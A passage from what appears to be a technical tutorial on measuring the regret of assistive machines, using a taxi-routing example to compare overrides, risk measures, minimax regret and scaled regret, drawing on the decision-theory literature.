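As the override cost c rises, regret rises at half the rate until c reaches 2. Beyond that point, the override cost exceeds the 2 that a bold passenger saves by taking the better route. At an override cost of 3, nobody overrides a car that proposes B, and regret returns to 1, the same as for the car that doesn't interact. Proposing A would be worse, because the cautious passenger would still override at a cost of 3 to avoid a loss of 10, and the average regret would be 1.5.

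The possibility of an override also changes what the car should propose. Suppose six passengers in ten are bold and the rest are cautious. If nobody can correct the car, it should take B, which gives a regret of 1.2, compared with 4 for A. If passengers can override the car, and each override adds 1 to regret, it should propose A instead. Only the four in ten who are cautious then need to override it, so regret is 0.4, compared with 0.6 if it proposes B. A designer who adds an override button to the best car designed without one, and doesn't change what it proposes, therefore gets only part of the benefit.

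### Asking, overriding and teaching

A machine could also ask the user to choose. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) models an automated adviser that decides in each period whether to pick a portfolio itself or ask the investor to pick one. Asking takes a fixed amount of the investor's time and attention. The paper compares this adviser with one that knows the investor's risk aversion, and proves that it performs nearly as well within a number of periods that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

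If the taxi asks every passenger, and being asked lowers a passenger's payoff by 1, everyone gets the right route but regret is 1, no better than taking B without asking. If the taxi instead proposes a route, and overriding it lowers the payoff by the same amount, regret is half as large because only the passengers who dislike the proposal override it.

The taxi passengers so far have always known what they want, but the investors modeled by Alsabah and colleagues don't know perfectly. Each choice they make reflects a risk aversion that is right on average but varies with mood and stress. A machine that has seen several choices can average out these errors. In the calibrated model, the adviser does better than the investor would alone, even if choosing is no burden to the investor.

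Suppose the cautious passenger acts half the time as if θ were 0.01 and half the time as if it were 0.09. Left alone, this passenger takes A on half of the trips, with an average cost of 45 by the true criterion. A car that had learned the average, 0.05, would take B every time, at a cost of 40. Letting this passenger override the car is no longer certain to reduce regret, because some of the overrides will be mistakes.

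Over repeated trips, the car can also learn from an override. Suppose again that passengers make no mistakes, that the override cost is 3, and that the same passenger takes two trips with independent costs. A bold passenger who overrides on the first trip incurs a cost of 34 + 3 = 37. If the car concludes that this passenger is bold, it proposes A on the second trip, which adds 34 for a total of 71. Staying silent on both trips would cost 36 + 36 = 72. The bold passenger therefore overrides, although the first trip alone would not justify it, and average regret over the two trips is 1.5.

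In another equilibrium, no passenger ever overrides. An override then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the car should infer from one, and the car may treat it as an accident and go on proposing B. A passenger who overrode once would have a total of 37 + 36 = 73, compared with 72 for staying silent, so silence is the best reply to this car. Regret over the two trips is 2. Nayyar and colleagues describe solutions like this, in which no member can improve the outcome by changing only their own strategy, and point out that in general they fall short of the best joint plan.

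When a human and a robot are in equilibrium, their regret depends on which equilibrium they have reached. If each follows a different equilibrium, they can do worse than in either one. In a related game, where the human's actions encode instructions for the robot, Hadfield-Menell found that an otherwise excellent strategy can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those actions differently from how the human encoded them.

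The passenger also has to know the car's belief and policy to predict how it will interpret an override. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, criticise earlier assistance games for unrealistically assuming that the human has this knowledge. In their algorithm, the human has an estimate of the robot's belief and revises that estimate by watching what the robot does. The assumption does little harm in a single taxi ride, where the passenger sees the proposed route before deciding, but it matters as soon as people act partly to teach the machine.

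### How regret changes with the prior

Capponi and colleagues ran their taxi experiment with three types of passenger, θ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and varied the prior over them. Their graphs show that as one type becomes more likely, regret may rise over part of the range and fall over the rest.

The two routes of the running example are enough to see why. With these three types, the costs and regrets are as follows.

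| θ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

Let p be the share of passengers with θ = 0.01, with the rest split equally between the other two types. A car that ignores risk always takes A, and its average regret is 40(1 − p). This regret falls linearly as p rises because more passengers are the bold type the car was built for, while the car's behavior stays the same.

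The car that serves the average type changes its choice with the prior, so its regret rises with p while it takes B and falls once it switches to A, as it did with two types. Here its regret is 2p until p reaches about 0.95, where it peaks at about 1.9, and 40(1 − p) after that. The peak is at a higher p than the 5/6 found with two types because sending a risk-averse passenger down A now causes an average regret of 40 instead of 10.

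With an override cost of 1, regret peaks at a different value of p. If the car proposes B, the bold passengers override and regret is p. If it proposes A, all the others override and regret is 1 − p. The car chooses the proposal with the smaller regret, so regret is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5. The peak moves because correcting either mistake costs 1, so it no longer matters that one mistake is larger than the other.

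Regret also does not necessarily rise with uncertainty. A silent car has no regret when its passengers are evenly split between θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, because both types want B. If nine in ten passengers have θ = 0.01, the passenger's type is fairly certain, but the car's regret is 1.8.

### Two problems with the printed formulas

Capponi and colleagues print a maximum in place of a minimum. Applied to the two routes, the maximum would pick B for the bold passenger and A for the cautious one, for an average of (36 + 50)/2 = 43. The three strategies would then have regrets of −1, −5 and −5.5. These regrets would still rank the strategies correctly, but zero would no longer mean that the machine did as well as possible. The maximum is presumably a mistake carried over from a version with rewards.

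The second problem requires deciding whether the cost of overriding counts towards the value achieved, which the formulas leave unclear. If it does, regret at even odds is c/2 for an override cost c up to 2, and 1 for any higher cost. If it doesn't, regret is zero for every c below 2 and jumps to 1 just above 2, where the bold passenger gives up.

A measure used to score an assistant should include the burden on the user of correcting it. Otherwise, a car that proposed the wrong route on every trip would get a perfect score as long as its passengers always corrected it. The figure of 0.5 in the taxi example therefore includes this burden. In the experiments of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, regret covers only how well the robot acts on what it has inferred, so it leaves out whatever the human gives up in order to teach.

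There are also two ways to put φ into a regret formula. One applies φ to the achieved costs and to the best-case costs, then subtracts the second result from the first. The other computes the regret of each type and applies φ to those regrets. The two methods give the same result when φ is a plain average, but they can differ when φ takes the worst type. For a car that always takes B, the highest achieved cost and the highest best-case cost are both 40, so the first method gives zero even though the bold passenger could have had a better ride. The second gives 2, which is the bold passenger's loss and the car's maximum regret.

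### When the coordinator's plan is not an equilibrium

The coordinator has the same objective as the two players, which makes the theorem that its solution is an equilibrium plausible. The proof seems to require φ to be strictly monotone. A risk measure is monotone if raising some costs and lowering none never improves its value, and strictly monotone if doing so always worsens it.

The last column of the table of eight plans shows the difference. Suppose φ depends only on the worst-off type, which makes it monotone but not strictly so. The coordinator's best value is 40, and two plans reach it. The car proposes B in both, but the bold passenger overrides in one and nobody overrides in the other. The coordinator is indifferent between them because the bold passenger's cost, 35 or 36, doesn't affect the maximum. The bold passenger would rather override, so the plan in which nobody does is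 not an equilibrium.

Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, prove the general version of this. Under a monotone measure, choosing the best action separately in every case gives an overall optimum. If the measure is strictly monotone, every overall optimum is also best in every case. The average value-at-risk, a popular measure that averages over the worst share of outcomes, is monotone but not strictly monotone. A designer who uses such a measure for φ can still find an equilibrium by picking the right one of the tied solutions.

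If φ isn't even monotone, there may be no right solution to pick. Let φ be the average over types plus 0.3 times the variance over types. When the car proposes B and the bold passenger overrides, the costs of 35 and 40 give 37.5 + 0.3 × 6.25 = 39.375. When nobody overrides, the costs of 36 and 40 give 38 + 0.3 × 4 = 39.2. This is the lowest value of all eight plans, so the coordinator's only solution has the bold passenger accept a worse ride to make the two passengers' costs more equal. A bold passenger who was free to choose would refuse, so the pair can't reach the coordinator's value of 39.2, and an evaluator who used it as the same-information benchmark would be asking too much of the machine.

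This problem affects the theorem's generality but not the taxi figures of 5, 1 and 0.5, which use a plain average over types. That average is strictly monotone because every type has a positive probability. An equilibrium may also not exist when players are risk-averse. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that some equilibrium concepts that allow for risk aversion do not guarantee existence.

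Mean plus variance has the same defect when it serves as the human's measure. Suppose θ = 0.05 and the cautious passenger must choose between a certain cost of 100 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 50 + 125 = 175, which implies that the passenger prefers the certain cost. Nobody would, because the gamble never costs more than 100. The criterion is reasonable for routes as similar as A and B, but it penalises costs below the mean as heavily as costs above it. Alsabah and colleagues list alternatives that don't, such as the semideviation, which counts only departures from the mean in the bad direction. With a weight of 1 on the average upward departure, the gamble scores 50 + 25 = 75, which is better than the certain cost.

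### Why the variance of a journey does not split by period

Planners usually solve a game over several periods by backward induction. They find the best last move for every situation, then the best second-to-last move given that, and so on back to the start. This works for an average loss, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages. It can fail for variance, because variances don't generally add up this way and what has already happened can change which last move is best.

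Suppose the cautious passenger's journey has two legs. The first costs 0 or 40 with equal probability. For the second, the car can take a fast road with a certain cost of 10 or a slow road with a certain cost of 34. If it always takes the fast road, the total is 10 or 50, with a mean of 30 and a variance of 400, and the criterion is 30 + 20 = 50.

Now suppose the car takes the slow road after a lucky first leg and the fast road after an unlucky one. The total is 34 or 50, with mean 42 and variance 64, so the criterion comes to 42 + 3.2 = 45.2. The passenger's own criterion therefore favors a plan that wastes 24 whenever the first leg goes well. But once a lucky first leg has added nothing to the total, the only remaining choice is between adding 10 and adding 34, and the passenger will want the fast road. Backward induction starts from that last choice, so it produces the plan that scores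 50 instead of the one that scores 45.2.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes the same behaviour in an investor who, after unexpectedly large gains, seeks losses to keep the variance down. The paper also proves that, in some problems, a policy that uses the total reward so far does strictly better than one that uses only the current state. In the assistance game, the current state and the machine's belief are enough for an optimal joint policy when rewards simply add up, but they are therefore no longer enough here.

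Second, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. The proof uses a process that either ends at once with a total of zero or goes through a series of stages that each add or subtract a given whole number. The variance can be zero only if some choice of signs makes the total zero, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a well-known hard problem.

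Nayyar and colleagues state their result for expected total cost, where backward induction is valid. With a variance over the whole horizon, the coordinator still faces a decision problem with a hidden state, but the standard methods for POMDPs don't solve it. Capponi and colleagues partly concede this in their closing section, where they discuss whether the risk measure separates over time.

There are several ways around the problem, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) keeps the criterion but changes the method. It measures the spread around a fixed number y instead of the mean. For a given y, the penalty on each outcome depends only on the total, so backward induction works again as long as the planner keeps track of the total so far. The algorithm finds the best policy for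 y, sets y to that policy's mean, and repeats.

For the two-leg journey, if the algorithm starts at y = 42, it finds the plan worth 45.2 and stops there, because that plan's mean is also 42. If it starts at y = 30, it chooses the fast road every time, which has a mean of 30, and stops at 50. Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, and a global one under an extra condition. In their experiments, it always found the global optimum for the portfolio and queueing problems but only local optima for inventory management.

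Others, such as Alsabah and colleagues, change the criterion by applying it to each period separately and adding up the results, which makes backward induction valid. This would suit a passenger who dislikes an unpredictable stretch of road, but not one who cares only about when the whole journey ends. The per-period and whole-journey criteria agree when the costs of different periods are independent and the machine's later choices don't depend on how earlier costs turned out, which is why adding up the two separate taxi trips was valid.

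Few other measures behave consistently over time. Pichler and colleagues cite a result about coherent measures, a standard class with monotonicity and several other reasonable properties. Within that class, a measure that depends only on the probabilities of the different costs can be worked out stage by stage only if it is the plain average or the worst case. Anything between those two has to be built from one-step measures, and the result differs from the same measure applied to the total cost.

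In a third approach, the decision maker accepts that they will reconsider later and plans around it. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) take this approach in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, where the client's risk aversion also changes with age, markets and circumstances. They judge the adviser by the gap between the client's actual risk aversion and the adviser's estimate of it. This gap is not regret, since a wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice. They find that an adviser can consult a client too often, because clients report less risk aversion after market gains and more after losses. Wealthfront, a firm they cite, lets clients change their risk score only once a month.

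The choice among these repairs determines the benchmark. A car that always takes the fast road has a regret of 4.8 if the benchmark can commit to a plan in advance, and zero if the benchmark has to make choices that the passenger will still endorse halfway. If the tested car can commit but the benchmark can't, the car that wastes time after a lucky start has a regret of −4.8. An evaluator should give the benchmark and the tested car the same power to commit. For a real taxi, that probably means neither can commit, since few passengers would tolerate a car that took the slow road on purpose.

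## Averaging over possible users or taking the worst case

A machine has a separate regret for each type of user it might serve. A car that always takes route B has a regret of 2 with the bold passenger and 0 with the cautious one. A car that always takes route A has regrets of 0 and 10, respectively. Neither car is better for both passengers, so an evaluator who wants to rank them has to combine the regrets across types, and the common methods can produce different rankings.

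Write r(M; θ) for the regret of machine M with a user of type θ.

- Expected regret is the average of r(M; θ) over types, weighted by the prior.
- Maximum regret is the largest r(M; θ) among the types that the evaluator considers possible.
- Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any machine can reach.
- A quantile of regret is a level that a stated share of users do not exceed. The 90% quantile is the smallest number x such that at least 90% of users have a regret of x or less.

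The table applies three of these to the two cars, for two populations of passengers.

| Share of bold passengers | Car | Expected regret | 90% quantile | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Always takes A | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 85% | Always takes B | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | Always takes A | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 95% | Always takes B | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |

A has lower expected regret in both populations, and B has lower maximum regret in both. The regret quantile is lower for B in one population and for A in the other.

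Expected regret suits an operator who serves many people, knows roughly who they are and cares about the total loss. But it lets many small gains outweigh a few large losses. When 95% of passengers are bold, the car that always takes A has by far the lower average regret, but every cautious passenger loses 10 on every trip.

Maximum regret requires no prior, and it gives a guarantee for each individual user. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can outperform it by more than δ, whichever of the possible objectives is the true one (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*).

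A quantile lets the evaluator set aside the rarest users, but it does not measure how badly the machine treats them. The 90% quantile for the car that takes A would still be 0 if each cautious passenger lost 10,000. Regan and Boutilier similarly object that a percentile criterion for value is neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance. A quantile is most useful when reported alongside an average or a maximum.

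### Expected regret ranks machines as expected value does

Let V*(θ) be the benchmark's value for a user of type θ and V(M; θ) the value that machine M achieves. Then

E[ r(M; θ) ] = E[ V*(θ) − V(M; θ) ] = E[ V*(θ) ] − E[ V(M; θ) ].

The first term on the right does not contain M, so it is the same for every machine. Ranking machines from lowest to highest expected regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected value. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, call this result well known, and Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, derive it for costs.

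An engineer who trains a machine to minimise expected regret is thus solving the same problem as one who trains it to maximise expected reward. The subtraction only gives the scale a meaningful zero. An average regret of 1 means that a better-informed car could save 1 on average, which can't be worked out from an average cost of 38 alone.

The proof assumes that all the machines are measured against the same benchmark. The omniscient assistant takes the user's policy as given, so if people behave differently with different machines, V* varies by machine and the two rankings can differ. A machine that makes its users careless might have low regret only because even an omniscient assistant could do little for careless users. The fully informed pair avoids this problem because it chooses the human's policy as well.

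When five in six passengers are bold, the taxi's two routes have equal expected regret and equal average cost. If q is the share of bold passengers, route A's average cost, 34q + 50(1 − q), is lower than the other route's, 36q + 40(1 − q), exactly when q is above 5/6. The car should take A only above that share, so a simple majority of bold passengers is not enough.

A decision that rests on an average can depend on very fine details of the prior. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are, and going back earns nothing. The robot can also spend 4,999 to open the box and count the broken cupcakes, and then make the right choice.

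At even odds, counting has the highest expected value. If the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51, the robot should carry on, and if it is 0.49, it should go back. The choice of action makes little difference near even odds. At 0.51, counting instead of carrying on lowers the expected value by 99. But a robot that doesn't know the odds can't tell whether they are close to even. Counting has a regret of 4,999 however many cupcakes are broken, while each of the other actions has a regret of 10,000 in one of the two cases, so counting is the minimax regret choice.

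### Guarding against the worst case

A taxi that has to commit to one route minimises its maximum regret by taking B, which limits it to 2. It can lower that maximum by choosing at random. If it takes A with probability x, the bold passenger's expected regret is 2(1 − x) and the cautious passenger's is 10x. Both equal 5/3 when x = 1/6. Raising x would increase the cautious passenger's regret and lowering it would increase the bold passenger's, so 5/3 is the minimax regret.

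This calculation applies the passenger's risk criterion after the coin is tossed, to whichever route comes up, and then averages the two totals. A passenger who judges the whole gamble in advance faces extra variance of 25x(1 − x), because the two routes have different means. The best x is then about 0.156, and the minimax regret is about 1.72.

The taxi's unavoidable regret also has a maximum of 5/3 over all mixes of bold and cautious passengers, reached when five in six are bold. The two figures agree because minimax regret describes a game between the machine and an adversary who picks the passenger's type. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest expected regret that a machine can guarantee by randomising equals its smallest expected regret under the least favourable prior.

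The guarantee comes with higher average regret if the two types of passenger are equally common. The randomising car has a regret of 5/3 with every passenger, so its average is also 5/3, compared with 1 for a car that always takes B.

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, extend the idea to games in which each player knows only a set that contains the other players' types. They prove that if players can randomise, every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which all players minimise their maximum regret. Such an equilibrium may not exist if players cannot randomise.

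An evaluator who uses no prior must still decide which types to include, because maximum regret depends on that choice. Suppose the evaluator adds a passenger with θ = 0.2, for whom route A has a regret of 55. The best probability of taking A drops from 1/6 to 2/57, or about 0.035, and the cautious passenger with θ = 0.05 no longer affects the answer. This happens however rare the new type is, whereas under a prior, a type that makes up one passenger in a million would hardly matter.

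Anderson and Zachary show that this is typical. If a decision consists of n numbers from a convex set, then under fairly mild conditions at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. The taxi chooses one number, the probability of taking A, so two types are enough to determine its choice. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

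Worst-case rules also ignore how many possibilities count against a choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. Alex will eat an unmarked bar that must be either Swiss or American, and also one that must be either Swiss or French. A worst-case rule that fits these choices, and similar ones for other countries, must also have Alex eat a bar that could come from any of six countries. Under an averaging rule, each additional country would make the bar less likely to be Swiss, and with enough countries Alex might refuse it.

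### Why not maximise the lowest value?

Maximin is a worst-case rule that does not use regret. It picks the option whose lowest value is highest or, for costs, the option whose highest cost is lowest. For the bold and cautious passengers, route A can cost 50 and route B at most 40, so maximin picks route B, as minimax regret does.

If a passenger whose θ is 0.018 replaces the cautious one, A costs the new passenger 37.2 and B costs 36.8. The bold passenger's costs are still 34 and 36. Maximin picks B because its highest cost is 36.8, against 37.2 for A. Compared with A, this lowers the new passenger's cost by 0.4 and raises the bold passenger's by 2. Minimax regret picks A because its maximum regret is 0.4, against 2 for B.

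Savage called the maximin rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, as quoted in lecture notes from cemmap, a microeconometrics research centre in London. He also objected that in some cases no amount of relevant evidence would change what the rule recommends. Anderson and Zachary point out that a scenario in which every option does badly can determine the maximin choice, even though the choice makes almost no difference in that scenario.

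They also compare the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost is 0.3429 under maximin and 0.3286 under minimax regret. A planner who used the true probabilities could reach the lowest possible average, 0.325. In this small test, minimax regret therefore comes within about 1% of the lowest possible average cost without using the probabilities.

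Many operators know something about their users but not the exact share of each type. They can use a compromise called minimax expected regret, which finds each action's highest expected regret under any plausible prior and picks the action for which that figure is lowest. If the share of bold passengers is between 0.85 and 0.95, the highest expected regret is 1.5 for route A and 1.9 for route B, so the car should take A. If the share could be as low as 0.7, the highest expected regret for A rises to 3 and the car should take B. The rule reduces to expected regret when there is a single prior and to maximum regret when every possible prior is included.

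Halpern and Leung give each prior a weight, which falls when the evidence fits that prior poorly. Suppose a passer-by tells the delivery robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the hypothesis that ten are broken gets a weight of 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on is then about 3,900, which is less than the 4,999 for counting, so the robot should carry on.

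### Asking the questions that reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to a machine that has to plan over many steps without knowing the user's exact rewards. The machine knows how its actions change the world, but it knows only that the reward function r lies in some set ℛ. For example, it may have an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. A vector f describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, so the policy's value is the product r · f. The definition has three stages:

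R(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f)

MR(f, ℛ) = max over r in ℛ of R(f, r)

MMR(ℛ) = min over f of MR(f, ℛ)

R is the regret of policy f if the true rewards are r, where g ranges over all policies. MR is the maximum regret of f over the possible rewards, and MMR is the minimax regret, the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. The reward function corresponds to the user's type.

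The set ℛ usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so a computer can't check them one by one. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which keeps a short list of troublesome cases and adds to it only when necessary. For the taxi, it could go as follows:

1. The list is empty, so the car may pick any policy. Suppose it picks A.
2. A search for the passenger who suffers most finds the cautious one, with a regret of 10, and adds this passenger to the list.
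3. The best policy against the list is now B, with a regret of 0. The search finds the bold passenger, with a regret of 2, and adds this one too.
4. The best policy against both passengers takes A with probability 1/6 and has a maximum regret of 5/3. The search finds nobody with a higher regret, so the procedure stops.

Planning against the list is easy, but finding the worst case takes a lot of computation. Under maximin, planners can often work through a problem one step at a time. Doing so under minimax regret would let the adversary choose new rewards at each step, as if the passenger could be bold at one junction and cautious at the next. Regan and Boutilier therefore solve the whole problem at once, with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which is feasible only for small problems. A relaxed version that allows fractions runs much faster, and its average error was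 well under 10% in their tests.

The machine can shrink ℛ by asking the user whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. If b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward, either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. In the first, the machine always picks the reward with the widest interval. In the second, it multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's best policy, would take that action in that state, and picks the reward with the largest product.

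They tested these methods on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. With the weighted questions, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The machine had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. It needed the rest only to prove that the policy was good.

The machine achieved this while still uncertain about most of the rewards. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Similarly, to choose the better route, the taxi only has to determine whether its passenger's θ is above or below 1/60, where the two routes are equally good.

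Regan and Boutilier also ran the weighted questions with maximin policies. After the first few questions, the regret-based machine did better even on maximin's own measure, because its questions were more informative. They also tested a larger problem, with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a controller shared computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based machine's questions covered 12% of the 900 rewards, and the maximin machine's covered 68%.

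All of these users were simulated and answered every question correctly. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers for later work. A single wrong answer could remove the true reward function from ℛ, and the computed maximum regret would no longer be a guarantee.

### An unused route can change the choice

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Milnor had already begun to study decision criteria through such axioms in *Games Against Nature* (1951).

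Suppose the taxi can also take a third route, C, whose cost has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1,000, so it costs the bold passenger 20 and the cautious passenger 60.

| Route | Regret, bold | Regret, cautious | Maximum regret | Maximum regret before C opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 | (not available) |

A car that minimises its maximum regret used to take B and now takes A, although nothing about A or B has changed and the car never takes C. The new route lowers the bold passenger's best cost from 34 to 20, which adds 14 to that passenger's regret on both of the old routes. (If the car may randomise, it takes B with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9, for a maximum regret of about 8.9. It then has no use for A.)

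Expected regret does not have this problem. Route C adds 14q to the expected regret of both A and B, so their order stays the same. Anderson and Zachary prove that only averages avoid it. If a rule minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and always satisfies the independence principle, it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

Minimax regret can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose three types of passenger face costs of 0, 2 and 3 respectively on route A, 2, 3 and 0 on route B, and 3, 0 and 2 on route C. If only A and B are open, their maximum regrets are 3 and 2, so the rule picks B. By the same calculation, it picks C over B and A over C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that a single preference order can't represent such a rule, and that representing it requires a list of what the decision maker would choose from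 each possible set of options.

Someone who controls the list of options can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with the right costs. They raise this as a concern for public planning, where rival firms propose projects and the operator of Britain's electricity grid has used minimax regret. Comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one makes the rule harder to manipulate this way.

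The same thing could happen in a test of assistants. If the benchmark for each type of user is the best of the machines that took part, a new entrant that does very well for one type could reverse the ranking of two others. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the benchmark in advance, based on everything a machine could do in the task.

Options can also disappear during a task. Suppose route C branches off at the first junction. Before the junction, the car plans to take A, with a maximum regret of 14. After the junction, only A and B remain, and a car that recalculates will switch to B. It would stick to A if it still counted C in the benchmark. Halpern and Leung describe a diner who goes to a Chinese restaurant planning to order plain rice but then orders a stir-fry, because the Italian restaurant is no longer an option. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms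 for a version of minimax regret that avoids such reversals as information comes in.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that route C is relevant because it is the best route for the bold passenger, who loses much more on B once C is open. The economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret include a weaker independence principle, under which an option can affect the ranking of the others only if it is strictly the best for some type. Adding a route that is worse than B for everybody would therefore not change the ranking. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret thus rules out the decoy effect, in which an inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

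Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats failures of the full principle, including the reversals, as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision maker is not working with a single set of probabilities (a prior).

Maximin satisfies the full independence of irrelevant alternatives but violates a strong principle about unavoidable risk, which requires that losses nobody can influence should not affect the choice, even if they differ from type to type. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, start from axioms that both maximin and minimax regret satisfy. If we add full independence and a weak principle about unavoidable risk, only maximin remains. If we instead add Stoye's weaker version of independence and the strong principle, only minimax regret remains.

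Maximin picked B for the passengers with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.018. Suppose bold passengers also have to pay a toll of 10 on every route. The highest cost becomes 44 for A and 46 for B, so maximin switches to A, even though no choice of route avoids the toll. Minimax regret picks A with or without the toll.

For an assistant, sensitivity to the toll seems worse than sensitivity to route C, because the toll has nothing to do with how well the car chooses, and the car could have offered route C. This defence works only if the machine actually has the options in the benchmark.

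### Comparing one user's loss with another's

Averaging regret and taking its maximum both treat a loss of 1 as meaning the same for every user. Suppose we divide all the cautious passenger's totals by ten. Route A's regret for this passenger falls from 10 to 1. Both rules then switch from B to A, because A has the lower expected regret (0.5 against 1, with equal numbers of both types) and the lower maximum regret (1 against 2).

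The cautious passenger would still make the same choices, because dividing every total by ten leaves their order unchanged. The machine therefore can't find the right scale by watching what people choose. The taxi criterion fixes the scale by giving the mean cost a weight of 1 for everyone. If the cost is in minutes, this assumes that a minute is worth the same to each passenger, which may well be false.

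Using regret doesn't avoid the need to compare different users' values, even though each user's regret is the difference between two of that user's own values. Puppe and Schlag consider a single decision maker facing different states of the world. They show that if all the possible payoffs in some states are lower than all those in the others, the axioms behind minimax regret also allow a rule that ignores one of the two groups of states completely. When users' types take the place of states, the comparison is between different people, and the axioms don't justify it.

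Evaluators often divide regret by another quantity to try to put users on a common scale. The table compares absolute regret with two scaled versions, all defined for costs. The names are not standard, so readers should check the divisor.

| Measure | Formula | Bold passenger on B | Cautious passenger on A | Unchanged if all of a user's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | achieved − best | 2 | 10 | rise by a fixed amount |
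| Relative | (achieved − best) ÷ best | 5.9% | 25% | are multiplied by a positive number |
| Proportional | (achieved − best) ÷ (worst − best) | 100% | 100% | change in either way |

Relative regret is the competitive ratio minus one. The competitive ratio is the achieved cost divided by the best cost, and computer scientists use it to judge algorithms that must act before they have seen all their input. Relative regret depends on where the cost scale has its zero. Adding a fixed fare of 100 to every trip lowers the cautious passenger's relative regret on A from 25% to about 7%, although the car has made the same mistake.

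Proportional regret does not depend on the zero or unit of a user's scale, but it does depend on the worst option available. With only two routes, every mistake counts as 100%. If six passengers in ten are bold, the car should therefore take A, which is wrong for fewer people, even though average absolute regret is lower for B (1.2, against 4 for A). Adding a terrible route that costs the bold passenger 1,034 would reduce this passenger's proportional regret on B from 100% to 0.2%. Proportional regret is also undefined for a user who finds all the options equally good.

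If two possible users have exactly opposite preferences and the machine can't learn which one it is serving, its worst-case proportional regret is at least 50%. Whatever is best for one user is worst for the other, so their proportional regrets under any policy add up to 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more.

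## How much regret one episode of help must involve

A user who turns down three suggestions before reaching the right folder may have a careless assistant, or may want a folder that nobody could have guessed. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how much regret even a good assistant could not avoid on that task. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and later Fern and colleagues, give a limit on this regret for a restricted but common kind of help. The limit depends on how uncertain the assistant is about the goal at the start, not on the length of the task.

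### Hidden goals and free offers

Their general model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, is close to an assistance game in which the user's policy is given and the user's type is a goal. At the start of an episode, the user draws a goal g from a finite set with probability P(g) and keeps it until the episode ends. The user and the assistant then take turns acting.

This model is too permissive for a general guarantee. The user may act so badly that the actions reveal nothing about the goal, or may ignore good help, and the assistant may do damage. The helper-action version excludes all three problems with these rules:

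- Before each user action the assistant makes one offer, which matches one of the actions the user could take.
- In each state, each goal has a set of acceptable actions. If the offer matches one of them, the user takes that action and gains a bonus of 1.
- If it doesn't, the user takes some other acceptable action and gains and loses nothing.
- The world responds to the user's action and not to the offer.

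Suggested shortcuts in a folder menu roughly fit these rules, and so does a doorman who opens one door before each step the user takes. The user would accept every offer from an omniscient assistant, so regret is the number of rejected offers. An assistant with 97 accepted offers over 100 steps has a regret of 3.

### Each rejection halves what is left

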